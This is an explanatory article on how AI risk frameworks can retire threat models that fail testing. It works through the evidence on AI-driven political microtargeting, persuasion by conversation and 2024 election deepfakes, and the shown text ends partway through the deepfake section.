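# How to retire AI threat models that fail empirical tests

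## What a threat model is and what it means for one to fail

In AI safety, a threat model, or scenario, is an account of who or what could cause harm with AI, through what steps, and how bad the harm would be. AI companies and regulators use threat models to decide which dangers to test for and which precautions to pay for. Several of the best-known threat models spread before anyone had tested them thoroughly. Researchers have since done that testing, and the people who maintain lists of threat models have to decide what to do with one that does poorly in testing.

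The idea of a threat model comes from computer security. *Your Security Plan*, a guide from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, uses the example of a house whose owner asks what in it is worth protecting, who might take it, how likely that is and how bad the loss would be. Suppose the owner fears that a burglar will climb through the bathroom window in August and take the jewelry. For that to happen, the house must be empty, the window must be wide enough for an adult, and the jewelry must be at home. Each of these is a link, a claim that must be true for the harm to follow. An owner who measures the window and finds it too narrow can stop worrying about the window, whatever the crime rate, though a burglar could still get in through the door.

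AI scenarios also have links. For example, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) divides political persuasion into two steps: a voter must first receive a message and then accept it. An experiment that pays people to read a chatbot's arguments tests acceptance, but doesn't show whether anyone would have read them unpaid. Some AI scenarios have no clear attacker, so *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) prefers the term "risk modeling", because "threat" suggests there is one.

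A risk framework is the document in which a developer or regulator lists the risks it tracks, how it tests for them and what it does at each level. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), from an industry body of large AI developers, dates the first ones to late 2023; more than a dozen companies now have one. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which OpenAI (2026) still calls the foundation of its approach, has three tracked categories of risk: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI tests for these risks and ties them to required safeguards, which are measures that prevent or limit a harm, such as filters, access rules or laws. To be tracked, a risk must meet five criteria: there is a traceable causal path to the harm, testers can measure the capability behind it, the harm is severe,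 existing tools do not already make it possible, and it is either immediate or impossible to remedy.

The criterion about existing tools is a question about uplift: how much better people do a task with AI than with the other tools they already have. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) expresses uplift as a ratio,

U = performance with AI ÷ performance without AI,

so that 1.0 means no gain and 5.0 means that people did five times as well. The ratio needs the raw numbers beside it. If one novice in a thousand finishes a task unaided and five in a thousand finish it with a chatbot, U is 5, and the chatbot has added four successes. If 400 in a thousand finish unaided and 600 with the chatbot, U is only 1.5, but there are 200 more successes.

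Measured uplift also depends on the comparison. OpenAI measures help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021, which include search engines. A comparison with no tools would make the chatbot look more helpful. Organizations also define uplift differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research institute RAND counts any gain in human performance, while the UK AI Safety Institute applies the term to harmful tasks and bad actors. Two reports of "no uplift" may therefore concern different things.

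### Why frameworks need a way to drop scenarios

Every entry in a framework costs money for as long as it stays there. OpenAI measures its tracked categories at each release that the framework covers, and it now releases models more often, so it has to pay for testing more often. *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?* (2024) describes experiments on AI persuasion as large, costly and hard to repeat whenever a new model appears. Tests also take up the time of specialists who could be testing something else. Safeguards need upkeep, and they can get in the way of legitimate users. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of biological research skills, which advance drug discovery but could also make weapons easier to build.

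False alarms also damage credibility, which is harder to measure. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists weakened trust among the effects of overestimating AI. A safety team that has warned of the same catastrophe three years in a row, with nothing to bear the warnings out, will struggle to get people to listen to its next warning, even if that one is correct and about a different risk.

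A list of threats also has to set priorities, which requires leaving some threats out. OpenAI limits its framework to harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so that the worst risks get proportionate attention. The EFF guide similarly advises readers to write down which threats are too rare or too harmless to worry about, because guarding everything against everything is "impractical and exhausting". If scenarios are added to a framework but never removed, it becomes a record of past worries, and readers can't tell from it what to do first.

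When OpenAI revised its framework in 2025, it split the category "Model Autonomy" and kept only one part, self-improvement, as a tracked risk. It moved two other parts, long-range autonomy and a model's ability to copy itself and survive, to "Research Categories", which it continues to study. It did this because it considered the threat models immature, not because they had failed a test. California's SB 53 requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year and to publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). Removing a tracked risk would presumably count as a material change.

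### Three scenarios and where they came from

Political microtargeting means tailoring a message to each recipient's traits to make it more persuasive. Fear of it predates chatbots. In 2018 a whistleblower told the *Observer* that the company Cambridge Analytica had used Facebook data to profile American voters and aim personalized advertisements at them, according to a report excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre as *Revealed*. The same year, Benkler and colleagues called microtargeted "dark ads" probably "the most important novel threat to democratic practice", as quoted in *Large Language Models as Instruments of Power* (2024). Language models seemed to remove the remaining obstacle, the labor of writing all those messages. In May 2023 Senator Josh Hawley asked Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, about models that predict opinion and help organizations tune their approach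 to voters. Altman called it "one of my areas of greatest concern", according to Senator Hawley's office in *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing, Raises Concerns about Election Integrity*. Many AI researchers worried more broadly about large-scale manipulation of public opinion, which ranked among the most plausible and worrying risks in a survey of 2,778 of them cited in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024).

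The deepfake scenario was tied to 2024, when almost three billion people were due to vote. The fear was that deepfakes, which are realistic AI-made images, audio or video of things that did not happen, would decide elections that year. In January 2024, the World Economic Forum (2024) ranked false information as the most severe risk the world faced over the next two years and linked its rise to generative AI. The ranking drew on the views of 1,490 experts, as Insurance Insider US reported in *Misinformation and disinformation pose biggest short-term risks*. Because the ranking covered false information of every kind, it is evidence of general alarm more than of a precise forecast about deepfakes.

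The biological scenario took shape in the summer of 2023. In June, *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) described a class exercise at MIT in which students without scientific training spent an hour testing whether chatbots could help a non-expert cause a pandemic. Soice and colleagues concluded from the chatbots' answers that such models would put dangerous biological agents within reach of people with little or no laboratory training. A month later Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a more guarded claim to the US Senate in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023). He said that the AI systems of the day could fill in some of the difficult steps toward a biological weapon, "but incompletely and unreliably". He saw a substantial risk that AI systems would fill in all of these steps within two to three years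 unless developers put guardrails in place.

### Four things that people call failure

When people say that a threat model has failed, they may mean that the mechanism does not work, that it works too weakly to matter, that it did not work on the systems tested, or that the harm did not appear by the predicted date. To see why the difference matters, suppose a bank recognizes its telephone customers by their voices. Its security staff fear that fraudsters will clone those voices with AI and empty the accounts, and they expect the first wave of attacks by Christmas. The bank hires two people to listen in on suspicious calls and starts testing the threat model.

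Suppose the staff discover that no caller can move money with a voice alone, because every transfer also needs a code from the customer's device. The mechanism does not work, and better cloning would not change that, because the caller would still lack the code. The bank can drop the scenario and give the two listeners other work. It should record the reason, because the attack could become possible if a manager later removes the code requirement to save customers time.

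Now suppose that transfers need no code and that voice clones sometimes succeed, costing $4,000 a year compared with $2 million lost to stolen cards. Voice cloning is then a real but trivial fraud, and it would be wrong to tell the staff it is a myth. The ordinary fraud desk can refund the victims and track the total. Someone has to track it because small losses per call add up once fraudsters can place millions of calls.

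Suppose testers try the three best voice-cloning programs on sale in March, and the bank's voice check rejects them all. They have learned only that those three programs failed in that test. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises reading any single study this way, as information about one configuration and not about AI in general. The bank therefore keeps the scenario and sets a date for the next test. It is normal to keep tracking a risk from advanced AI while tests show that the models can't yet cause the harm. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, could not yet pose severe risks in areas like biology and cybersecurity. It kept tracking both so that it would notice when that changed.

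Finally, Christmas passes without a wave of fraud. The bank got the date wrong, but it can't learn much more until it knows why. The fraudsters may have found easier targets, or they may have robbed people who haven't yet looked at their statements. If the two listeners scared them off, dismissing the listeners could bring on the wave. So the bank corrects the date, looks for the reason and keeps the listeners. Amodei's testimony, which covered a period that ended in July 2026, raises the same difficulty. The warning was about what AI systems would be able to do if nobody restrained them, and Anthropic had already begun restraining its own, so years without an attack can't refute it by themselves.

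Two of the five criteria in OpenAI's framework are a causal path to harm and severity. A threat model no longer meets the causal path criterion if its mechanism is broken, or the severity criterion if its effect is weak. It can still meet both if a test of today's systems doesn't show the predicted behavior, or if the predicted date passes without the harm. Those two results are the easiest to observe, which is one reason people abandon threat models too early.

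### The two errors

Dropping a threat model when the danger is real is a false negative, and keeping one when the danger isn't real is a false positive. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in a European Environment Agency report, Hansen and Tickner reviewed 88 cases that critics had described as needless health or environmental regulation and found that only four were false positives. The risk was real in about a third of the 88 cases. In another third, the science remained unsettled, and people had mistaken a lack of evidence of harm for evidence of safety.

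The count of four is low partly because the test was strict. A case qualified only if a government had acted and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the suspected risk was absent. The scare over the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine does not qualify because no regulator restricted the vaccine, even though large studies found no link to autism and fewer British children were vaccinated during the scare. The study better supports the narrower point that people who declare a risk unfounded often do so too soon.

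Real false positives can still do harm. In 1976, a new strain of swine flu made twelve soldiers ill at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one of them died. President Ford then set aside $135 million for vaccine to immunize the whole US population. About 40 million people got the vaccine, but the epidemic never came. According to Hansen and Tickner, the program caused some unintended deaths and diverted resources from other health risks. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until a clearer signal appeared, but the committee never properly discussed that middle course.

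How to balance the errors depends on how much harm each would do. Suppose the bank's two listeners cost $100,000 a year and would prevent a $10 million loss if the wave came. They are worth paying for as long as the chance of a wave in a given year is above 1%. If the loss were $10 billion, the break-even chance would be one in 100,000. That is why a scenario about biological weapons can be worth keeping despite evidence that would be enough to retire one about telephone fraud. But hardly any test can show that a chance is below one in 100,000, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that risk estimates for advanced AI are mostly qualitative and that the numbers that do exist often come from expert opinion. Anyone who applies this calculation to one catastrophe at a time will therefore never drop any of them. Comparing scenarios with each other makes more sense, because the money and specialists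 used for one are not available for the rest.

### The order of the work

To retire a scenario, someone first has to write down each step in it and state what would count against it, before any results come in. Otherwise its defenders can reinterpret it after every test. Researchers then gather evidence, from the field or from experiments, and work out which kind of failure it shows. They need to know that before they can say how far to lower the estimate of the risk.

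A lower estimate may justify changing a scenario's status. The scenario can remain a tracked category, move to a watch list, where people monitor risks without tying them to required safeguards, or leave the framework. The safeguards need a separate decision, because a filter built for one scenario may also help prevent another. Each test result should have an expiry date, after which it no longer counts as current evidence. Each downgraded scenario should have a reopening trigger, which is evidence named in advance that returns it to full review. The process also requires agreement on who decides, and on whether the burden of proof falls on those who want to keep a scenario or those who want to drop it.

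## Stating a scenario so that it can be tested, with microtargeting as the example

No experiment can contradict the claim that "microtargeting threatens democracy", because it doesn't specify how large the effect is or where the damage would appear. To test the scenario, researchers have to break it into a chain of claims that could each turn out false.

### From a fear to a list of links

One way to find the links is to start from the harm and keep asking what must be true for it to happen. Suppose the harm is that a campaign wins an election it would otherwise have lost, because it fitted its messages to voters' traits. The messages must have moved enough voters where the race was close, and done so in a real campaign, where people scroll past advertisements and hear from the other side too. Fitting the messages must have added to their effect. The campaign must also have known the voters'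 traits.

| Link | What has to be true | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | A campaign can work out voters' traits from data it can get | Predictions from the data do no better than guesses from age, sex and address |
| Matching | A message fitted to those traits persuades more than the best single message | In a large randomized experiment, the fitted message gains less than one percentage point over the best single one |
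| Campaign | The gain survives in a real campaign | Voters who get the targeted ads end up with the same views as similar voters who don't |
| Outcome | The gain is big enough to change a result | The largest effect that fits the data is smaller than the margin in close races |

The matching link needs the most careful wording, because the result depends on what the fitted message is compared with. To measure what personal data add, researchers need to compare it with the best single message, since a campaign without the data would try out several advertisements and show everyone the most effective one. A comparison with no message shows only whether the fitted message persuades, which any decent advertisement might do. A comparison with a message fitted to the wrong person may show a gap only because the wrong message put people off.

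The one-point threshold is a judgment, and someone else could defend half a point, although an experiment to detect half a point needs about four times as many participants. The exact number matters less than choosing it before the results arrive. Researchers do this by preregistration, which means publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis before they collect data. They can still change the plan, but readers can see that they did. For *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) had planned to sort political ads into two groups by the personality they suited. They switched to a continuous score, disclosed the change, and reported the original analysis as well. The keepers of a risk framework could do something similar by dating their table of links and keeping the old versions. The thresholds for microtargeting should have been set in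 2018, because anyone who sets them in 2026 has already seen the results.

### Blaming the right assumption

Even a well-stated prediction can fail for reasons unrelated to the threat model. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that scientists never test a hypothesis alone. They derive a prediction from the hypothesis together with assumptions about instruments, conditions and other theories. If the prediction fails, then the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false, but scientists can't deduce which from the failure alone. The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended the argument in 1951 to human knowledge as a whole, and philosophers now call it the Duhem-Quine problem.

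Astronomers met the problem in the 1840s, when Uranus kept straying from the path Newton's theory predicted. The theory could be wrong, or there could be a planet they didn't know about. Urbain Le Verrier assumed there was an unknown planet and calculated where it would have to be. In 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune within about a degree of that spot. Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, so Le Verrier proposed another planet, Vulcan, but nobody ever found it. This time Newton's theory was wrong, as Einstein showed in 1915.

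Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of science, accepted that people can always protect a theory by blaming an assumption. He called such a revision "progressive" if it predicts something new and some of that turns out to be true, as with Neptune, and "degenerating" if it only explains the failure away. If Le Verrier had said that Uranus sometimes wanders, he would have accounted for every observation without giving astronomers anywhere to look. With Vulcan, they at least knew where to look, which is why they could eventually give it up.

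People who defend a threat model can meet the same standard. If they blame a failed test on a weak AI model or an odd sample, they should write down what they expect a better test to show, and by when.

### Inferring traits, and what Cambridge Analytica did

The inference link has held up best. Simchon and colleagues cite a review that concluded from 327 studies that many personal characteristics, including sexual orientation, can be inferred from people's digital traces. They also cite research in which a computer given 300 of a person's Facebook likes judged their personality more accurately than their spouse did.

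Cambridge Analytica's claims went much further. Its chief executive, Alexander Nix, advertised the company's success at moving voters from one candidate to another by exploiting their psychological vulnerabilities. Those claims did a lot to spread the scenario, and for a long time few people outside the company could check them. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), was able to check them by examining 42 computers, 31 servers and more than 300,000 documents from the company, its parent SCL and others. In its final letter, the ICO told Parliament that the company had bought huge amounts of commercial data, mainly about American voters, combined them with data taken from Facebook, and built its models mostly with "off the shelf" tools (ICO, 2020). Some of the company's own staff worried about their leaders' public statements about its influence.

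The letter also said that investigators found no evidence that the company had worked on the 2016 Brexit referendum, apart from some early enquiries about data from the UK Independence Party. Simchon and colleagues still listed the Vote Leave campaign among the company's clients in 2024. The confusion may come from AggregateIQ, a firm associated with Cambridge Analytica, which did place Facebook ads for Vote Leave. According to the ICO, it used Facebook's standard tools.

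None of this shows that the ads had no effect. The regulator was looking for breaches of data law, and it found some. Facebook paid a £500,000 penalty, and a court fined SCL £18,000 for ignoring an enforcement notice. The regulator didn't measure whether anyone changed their vote. But its letter does remove the best-known reason for believing that the method worked, which was the sellers' claim that it did.

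### Fitted messages against the best single message

The strongest support for the matching link comes from experiments that Ben Tappin, Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues ran in 2022, as MIT News reported in *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*. They made video ads for an immigration bill and for a universal basic income, then showed them to more than 23,000 people to learn which ad worked on whom. A machine learning model used the results to match ads to people. Over 5,000 new participants then saw the ad picked for people like them, the ad that had done best overall, a random ad, or, in the control group, only basic information. The matched ads could be 70% more effective than the best single ad.

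That is a clear gain against the right comparison. But picking an ad on one trait, such as party, worked as well as picking it on up to four, so the result supports targeting but gives little support to the "micro" part. The benefit also varied a good deal between the policies. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, note that opinion on the basic income moved whichever ad people saw, while opinion on immigration clearly shifted only with targeting. The 70% gain is also relative, so if the best single ad moves opinion by two points, targeting adds 1.4 points.

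In the version of the scenario that alarmed senators in 2023, a language model writes the messages. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, tested that version on 8,587 people. Participants gave details such as their age, party and religion, and GPT-4 wrote a 200-word message on one of four political issues. One group read a message tailored to their own details, another a message tailored to someone else's, and another the best message GPT-4 could write for a general reader. Compared with a control group, messages tailored to the reader moved opinion by 4.83 percentage points and the general ones by 6.20. The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.226). Working back from that P-value gives a rough 95% interval for the effect of tailoring, from 3.6 points worse to just under one point better.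 Giving GPT-4 more traits, up to nine, didn't make its messages more persuasive either.

Fitting helped in Tappin's experiments and not in this one, most likely because Tappin's model had learned from thousands of reactions which ad suited which people, while GPT-4 had to guess from a list of traits. Most real campaigns are closer to GPT-4's position. David Rand, one of Tappin's coauthors, told MIT News that an online seller finds out whether a customer bought the product and can keep improving its targeting, whereas a campaign has great trouble finding out how its ads affected voters' opinions.

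Hackenburg and Margetts offered three explanations for the result, which illustrate the Duhem-Quine problem. Fitting messages to traits may be a poor strategy, because the best case for, say, sanctions on China appeals to most people for the same reasons. GPT-4 may also lack accurate information about what particular groups believe. Or it may have learned one typical view for each group in training, so that its messages came across as stereotypes. If the second or third explanation is right, the test was too weak to refute the threat model.

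Blaming GPT-4 is acceptable by Lakatos's standard because it leads to a prediction. If a model is given a person's actual views, instead of having to infer them from age and party, personalization should make it clearly more persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports something close to that test. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. In some conditions, the model received the participant's starting opinion and written reasons for it. In others, the researchers trained models on such data, or used a second model with access to the data to choose each reply. Personalization increased persuasion by 0.43 percentage points on average (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than one point. A typical conversation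 moved opinion by about nine points.

So the gain from fitting is probably real, but it is below the threshold. Someone could still argue that years of browsing history would reveal more than a short questionnaire does, but that is a new prediction and would need its own test.

### Why other experiments point the other way

Simchon and colleagues concluded from four studies that microtargeting is effective and that AI can automate it. About 2,850 people in the UK each rated how persuasive they found ten political ads, then filled in a questionnaire on openness to experience, one of the five personality traits psychologists commonly use. People gave slightly lower ratings to ads that didn't suit their own level of openness. The coefficients per standard deviation of mismatch were −0.07 and −0.08 for real Facebook ads, −0.03 for ads rewritten by ChatGPT, and −0.01, which was not statistically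 significant, for ads rewritten by the older GPT-3. The pattern doesn't look like a fluke, because it persisted in three further studies when a pop-up warned people that an ad might be targeting them (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025, *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*).

These studies compared ads that suited people with ads that suited them less, but not with the best single ad for everyone. Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment shows why that missing comparison matters. On support for NATO, the general message moved opinion by 8.37 points, messages fitted to the reader by 5.62, and messages fitted to someone else by 0.96. A campaign would therefore have done better to use the general message and ignore the personal data, but a team that tested only the fitted messages would have concluded that targeting makes messages almost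 six times as persuasive.

The outcomes differ as well. Simchon and colleagues asked people how persuasive an ad was but did not measure whether their opinions changed. They cite a meta-analysis in which the two kinds of measure correlate at 0.41, so one accounts for about a sixth of the variation in the other. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a study of how chatbots adapt to their users, describes experiments in which a chatbot's emotional language and personality changed people's trust and empathy but did not consistently change what they donated. Simchon and colleagues also calculated that a perfect match would persuade 2,490 more people in every 100,000 than a typical mismatch. They counted people as persuaded if their rating of an ad would cross the middle of a five-point scale, and a campaign can't assume that those people would vote differently.

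Other favorable results concern shopping. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* reports an experiment in which people shown an AI-written iPhone ad aimed at extraverts were willing to pay about $33 more for the phone for each standard deviation of extraversion.

Conversation is a third source of disagreement. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 debate people, and according to *Sensed but Not Told*, it outperformed human debaters when it had demographic information about its opponents. This result supports the matching link only to the extent that GPT-4 did worse without the information. Hackenburg and colleagues made that comparison with far more people and found the difference of 0.43 points. Their experiments also used conversations, so format alone can't explain why personal data seemed to matter more in the debates.

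### What happens in real campaigns

People in survey experiments are paid for their attention. The best-known evidence that fitted messages also work on people who aren't paid is *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017). Its three field experiments reached more than 3.5 million people with ads. Ads that matched people's extraversion or openness brought up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than ads that didn't match or weren't personalized.

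Dean Eckles and colleagues objected that Facebook's own software may have produced part of the difference. When an advertiser runs two ads, the platform shows each one to the users it predicts will respond, so the ads reach different people instead of randomly assigned groups. *New paper on using A-B tests for academic research* (2024) explains that this makes it impossible to separate the effect of an ad from the effect of the platform's choice of audience. In their *Reply to Eckles et al*, Matz and colleagues agreed that such software can threaten field studies in general, but argued that it was unlikely to explain their pattern of results. Even if they are right, they measured clicks and sales, and it is harder to change which candidate people vote for than which product they buy.

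A better way to test the campaign link is to remove the ads. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, by Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, reports an experiment that did this with Meta's cooperation for the six weeks before the 2020 US presidential election. Meta removed all political ads from the feeds of randomly chosen participants. For another group on Facebook, it removed only the ads that campaigns had targeted using their own data, such as lists of named voters. The samples had 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. Removing the ads had no detectable effect on turnout, knowledge, polarization or opinions of the candidates. For opinions of Donald Trump, the data rule out all but a tiny effect, of at most 0.024 standard deviations.

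Allcott and colleagues also recorded what the campaigns used targeting for. The campaigns aimed most of their ads at their own supporters, and 46% of the presidential ads asked for money while 26% tried to persuade. In the scenario, a campaign uses data to persuade undecided voters. The 2020 campaigns had the data and the budget to do this, but they used them more often for fundraising.

The experiment does not rule out an effect. It covered the end of a bitter race in which most people had already made up their minds, and the ads were made before generative AI was widespread. The data are also consistent with up to 30 extra votes per $1,000 of advertising, compared with about six in one estimate for television. A campaign could find that well worth paying for, even if the effect on the electorate as a whole would be hard to detect.

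Evidence for a larger effect comes from a study of voter suppression ads. Kim, Dahlke and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout*, used a browser tool to record the ads that about 13,500 Americans saw before the 2016 election, then looked up who had voted. Some ads urged a boycott of the election or gave false instructions for voting. These ads went disproportionately to non-white voters in majority-minority counties of closely fought states. Turnout was 65.89% among people who saw them and 67.75% among similar people who didn't. That gap of 1.86 points is wider than Trump's margin in Michigan, Pennsylvania or Wisconsin. Among non-white voters in the most heavily targeted places, the gap was 17.3 points.

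If the ads caused that gap, the outcome link holds for this kind of targeting. But Kim and colleagues couldn't assign the ads at random, and the advertisers may have chosen people who were already less likely to vote. The researchers adjusted for 35 characteristics, including past voting, and checked their method against turnout in 2012. Still, people who saw the suppression ads voted at about the same rate as people who saw no political ads. The estimate of 4.7 million lost votes also seems to apply the 1.86 points to every American of voting age, including those who never saw such an ad. The result is a good reason to study voter suppression further, but it provides little evidence about messages fitted to personality, because these advertisers mainly chose whom to discourage.

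### Persuasion by conversation

Personalization had little effect in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, while conversation and instructions to use evidence had more. A conversation with GPT-4o moved people 41% further than a 200-word message by the same model, and a conversation with GPT-4.5 moved them 52% further. Between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. Telling a model to argue with facts and evidence added 2.29 points over telling it only to be persuasive.

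Training also made a large difference. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in the training OpenAI gave them after pretraining were 3.5 points apart. The researchers also built a tool that generated at least a dozen possible replies and sent the one it predicted would be most persuasive. The tool raised a small free model that runs on a laptop from about six points to about nine, which matched an older version of GPT-4o. More people could therefore cause harm, since they need neither a large company's model nor anyone's personal data.

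The number of factual claims in a conversation seems to link these results. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and differences in the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation between conditions. The claims were often wrong. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. Falsehood itself doesn't appear to persuade people, though, because telling a model to make things up didn't make it significantly more persuasive.

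In *Nature*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) applied the method to real candidates. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) write in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* that these experiments covered three elections and 12 models. They add that neither this work nor the experiments in *Science* directly compared chatbots with campaign ads made by human professionals.

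All of these people talked politics with a chatbot because a researcher asked them to. Velez and colleagues studied what happens when people aren't asked to. They built a chatbot with the features of popular ones and gave people four weeks to get used to it. In August 2026, they randomly divided 3,160 users into groups. Over the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot subtly argued against each user's view on a universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The others had an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their mind.

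Eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. The researchers estimate that if the basic income had been on a ballot, the quiet method would have shifted about 1% of votes and the open conversation about 21%.

Velez and colleagues checked several possible causes of this small effect one at a time. Both models could argue persuasively about a basic income, since they moved opinion by 0.56 and 0.815 standard deviations in a separate experiment. An instruction to persuade quietly could also work. When the researchers used a similar instruction and paid people to discuss social media, it moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations. The remaining explanation was that people received little persuasion. The chatbot raised the basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of users never saw it do so, even after the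 researchers added features to steer people toward economic topics. When the subject did come up, the chatbot typically used 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

A company could push harder, but users would probably notice. Even with this restrained version, participants rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it. But the experiment covered only one policy, the researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions and didn't train it to persuade, and the participants knew they were in a study.

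### Narrowing one scenario and opening another

On this evidence, the keeper of a framework should drop the version of the microtargeting scenario in which AI reads each voter's psychology and writes the message that will move them. The inference link is sound, but the scenario also depends on the matching link, which adds less than half a point. The keeper should retain a narrower version, in which someone uses data to pick out a group of voters and sends them messages that keep them from voting. Its weak point is whether the messages cause lower turnout. This version would lose most of its support if researchers removed such ads at random in a future election and turnout in the targeted group didn't change.

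Persuasion by conversation should be a separate scenario. A framework that lists only "persuasion", as OpenAI's did until 2025, cannot record that one mechanism did badly in tests while another did well.

Replacing microtargeting with conversation as the mechanism of AI manipulation passes Lakatos's test for whether a change improves a failed theory or merely rescues it. The new scenario makes two predictions that the old one didn't, and both turned out to be true. If conversation is what persuades, chatbots should change minds without any personal data, and they should do it better than written messages from the same model.

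For the new scenario to happen, large numbers of voters must have long political conversations with a chatbot that someone has set up to persuade them. The conversations must change their opinions, enough of the change must last until election day, and it must affect how they vote. Experiments support the claim that conversations change opinions, and some of the change lasts for at least a month. The evidence is weakest on whether the conversations happen. In the last week of September 2026, with the US midterm elections approaching, conversations about elections or voting made up 0.51% of American conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, according to company figures that Velez and colleagues cite. Requests for advice on how to vote made up 0.01%. Another experiment with paid participants would add little here. Researchers could test this better with regular data from the chatbot companies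 on how often people talk politics with their products, and whether they do so more as an election gets closer.

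## Reading an absence of harm in the field, with the 2024 election deepfakes as the example

Nobody can run a controlled experiment on how deepfakes affect a national election, so researchers tested the deepfake scenario by observing the 2024 elections. Journalists and academics looked for damage and found little. That counts against the scenario only if somebody tried to cause the harm and observers would have noticed it. It is weaker evidence if safeguards prevented the harm, because the danger may return without them.

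### The forecast and the people who doubted it

In January 2024, the World Economic Forum warned alongside its risk ranking that AI was "amplifying manipulated and distorted information that could destabilize societies". Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan quote this warning in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*. It is hard to judge whether the warning came true, because it includes no description of what a destabilized society would look like. Experts on American elections warned more specifically of deepfakes that would make candidates appear to say or do things they hadn't, according to *‘Not the AI election’* (Tuquero, 2024). These could mislead voters, keep some of them from voting and help foreign adversaries. Observers can tell what to look for from a warning like that, even without an estimate of how many votes would be affected.

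Kapoor and Narayanan had doubted the forecast beforehand. When Meta made its language model LLaMA available to download in 2023, they argued that the release would not cause a huge increase in misinformation. One reason they later gave was that AI lowers the cost of producing false content but not the cost of getting it in front of people. The misinformation researchers Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier took a similar view in 2023, arguing that people who want false stories could already find plenty.

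Kapoor and Narayanan list similar alarms over the release of OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 and the 2020 US election. Their examples go back to 1912, when a bill in Congress would have made it a crime to edit a photograph without the subject's consent. Repeated false alarms are a good reason to give less weight to the next one from the same forecasters, but they are weaker evidence about deepfakes themselves, because the tools of 2024 could do things the tools of 2019 couldn't.

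### Counting the fakes of 2024

Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed all 78 entries in *WIRED* magazine's database of AI use in elections around the world. They judged that 39 involved no intent to deceive, including parodies, chatbots that got a fact wrong, and a candidate with laryngitis who used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters. Of the 39 deceptive cases, four were financial scams and 35 were attempts to mislead people about politics. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that none of the deceptive items would have cost more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI, using an actor or a photo editor.

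The cost estimate shows that the people behind these fakes could have managed without AI, but not that they would have. A few hundred dollars is trivial for a campaign, but it might deter someone acting alone on a whim, and it adds up for anyone who wants a thousand different fakes. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that a thousand fakes would compete for the same viewers. They also concede that the database may have gaps. A similar list by the German Marshall Fund, which started in September 2023, has 133 entries.

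Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, counted only fakes that had gone viral. They confirmed 16 during the British general election of July 2024 and 11 in the European Parliament and French elections combined, according to the IET, a professional body for engineers. Leaving out fakes that hardly anyone saw makes sense here, because they can't decide a national election. National Technology News' *Alan Turing Institute urges action after widespread election disinformation campaigns* reports that Sam Stockwell, who led the research, was reassured to see little sign of AI changing any result but warned against complacency.

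Other organizations looked at how much of the misinformation came from AI. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president for global affairs, wrote that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of all fact-checked misinformation in the 2024 elections, as Tuquero reports. AI's share of political misinformation was presumably higher, because Clegg's total included fact-checked misinformation on every subject. The News Literacy Project, an American education nonprofit, compared AI fakes only with cheap fakes, which are images or videos edited, staged or mislabeled without AI. In its collection of falsehoods about the US election, cheap fakes were seven times as common as AI-generated ones. In Bangladesh they were over 20 times as common, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute analysis.

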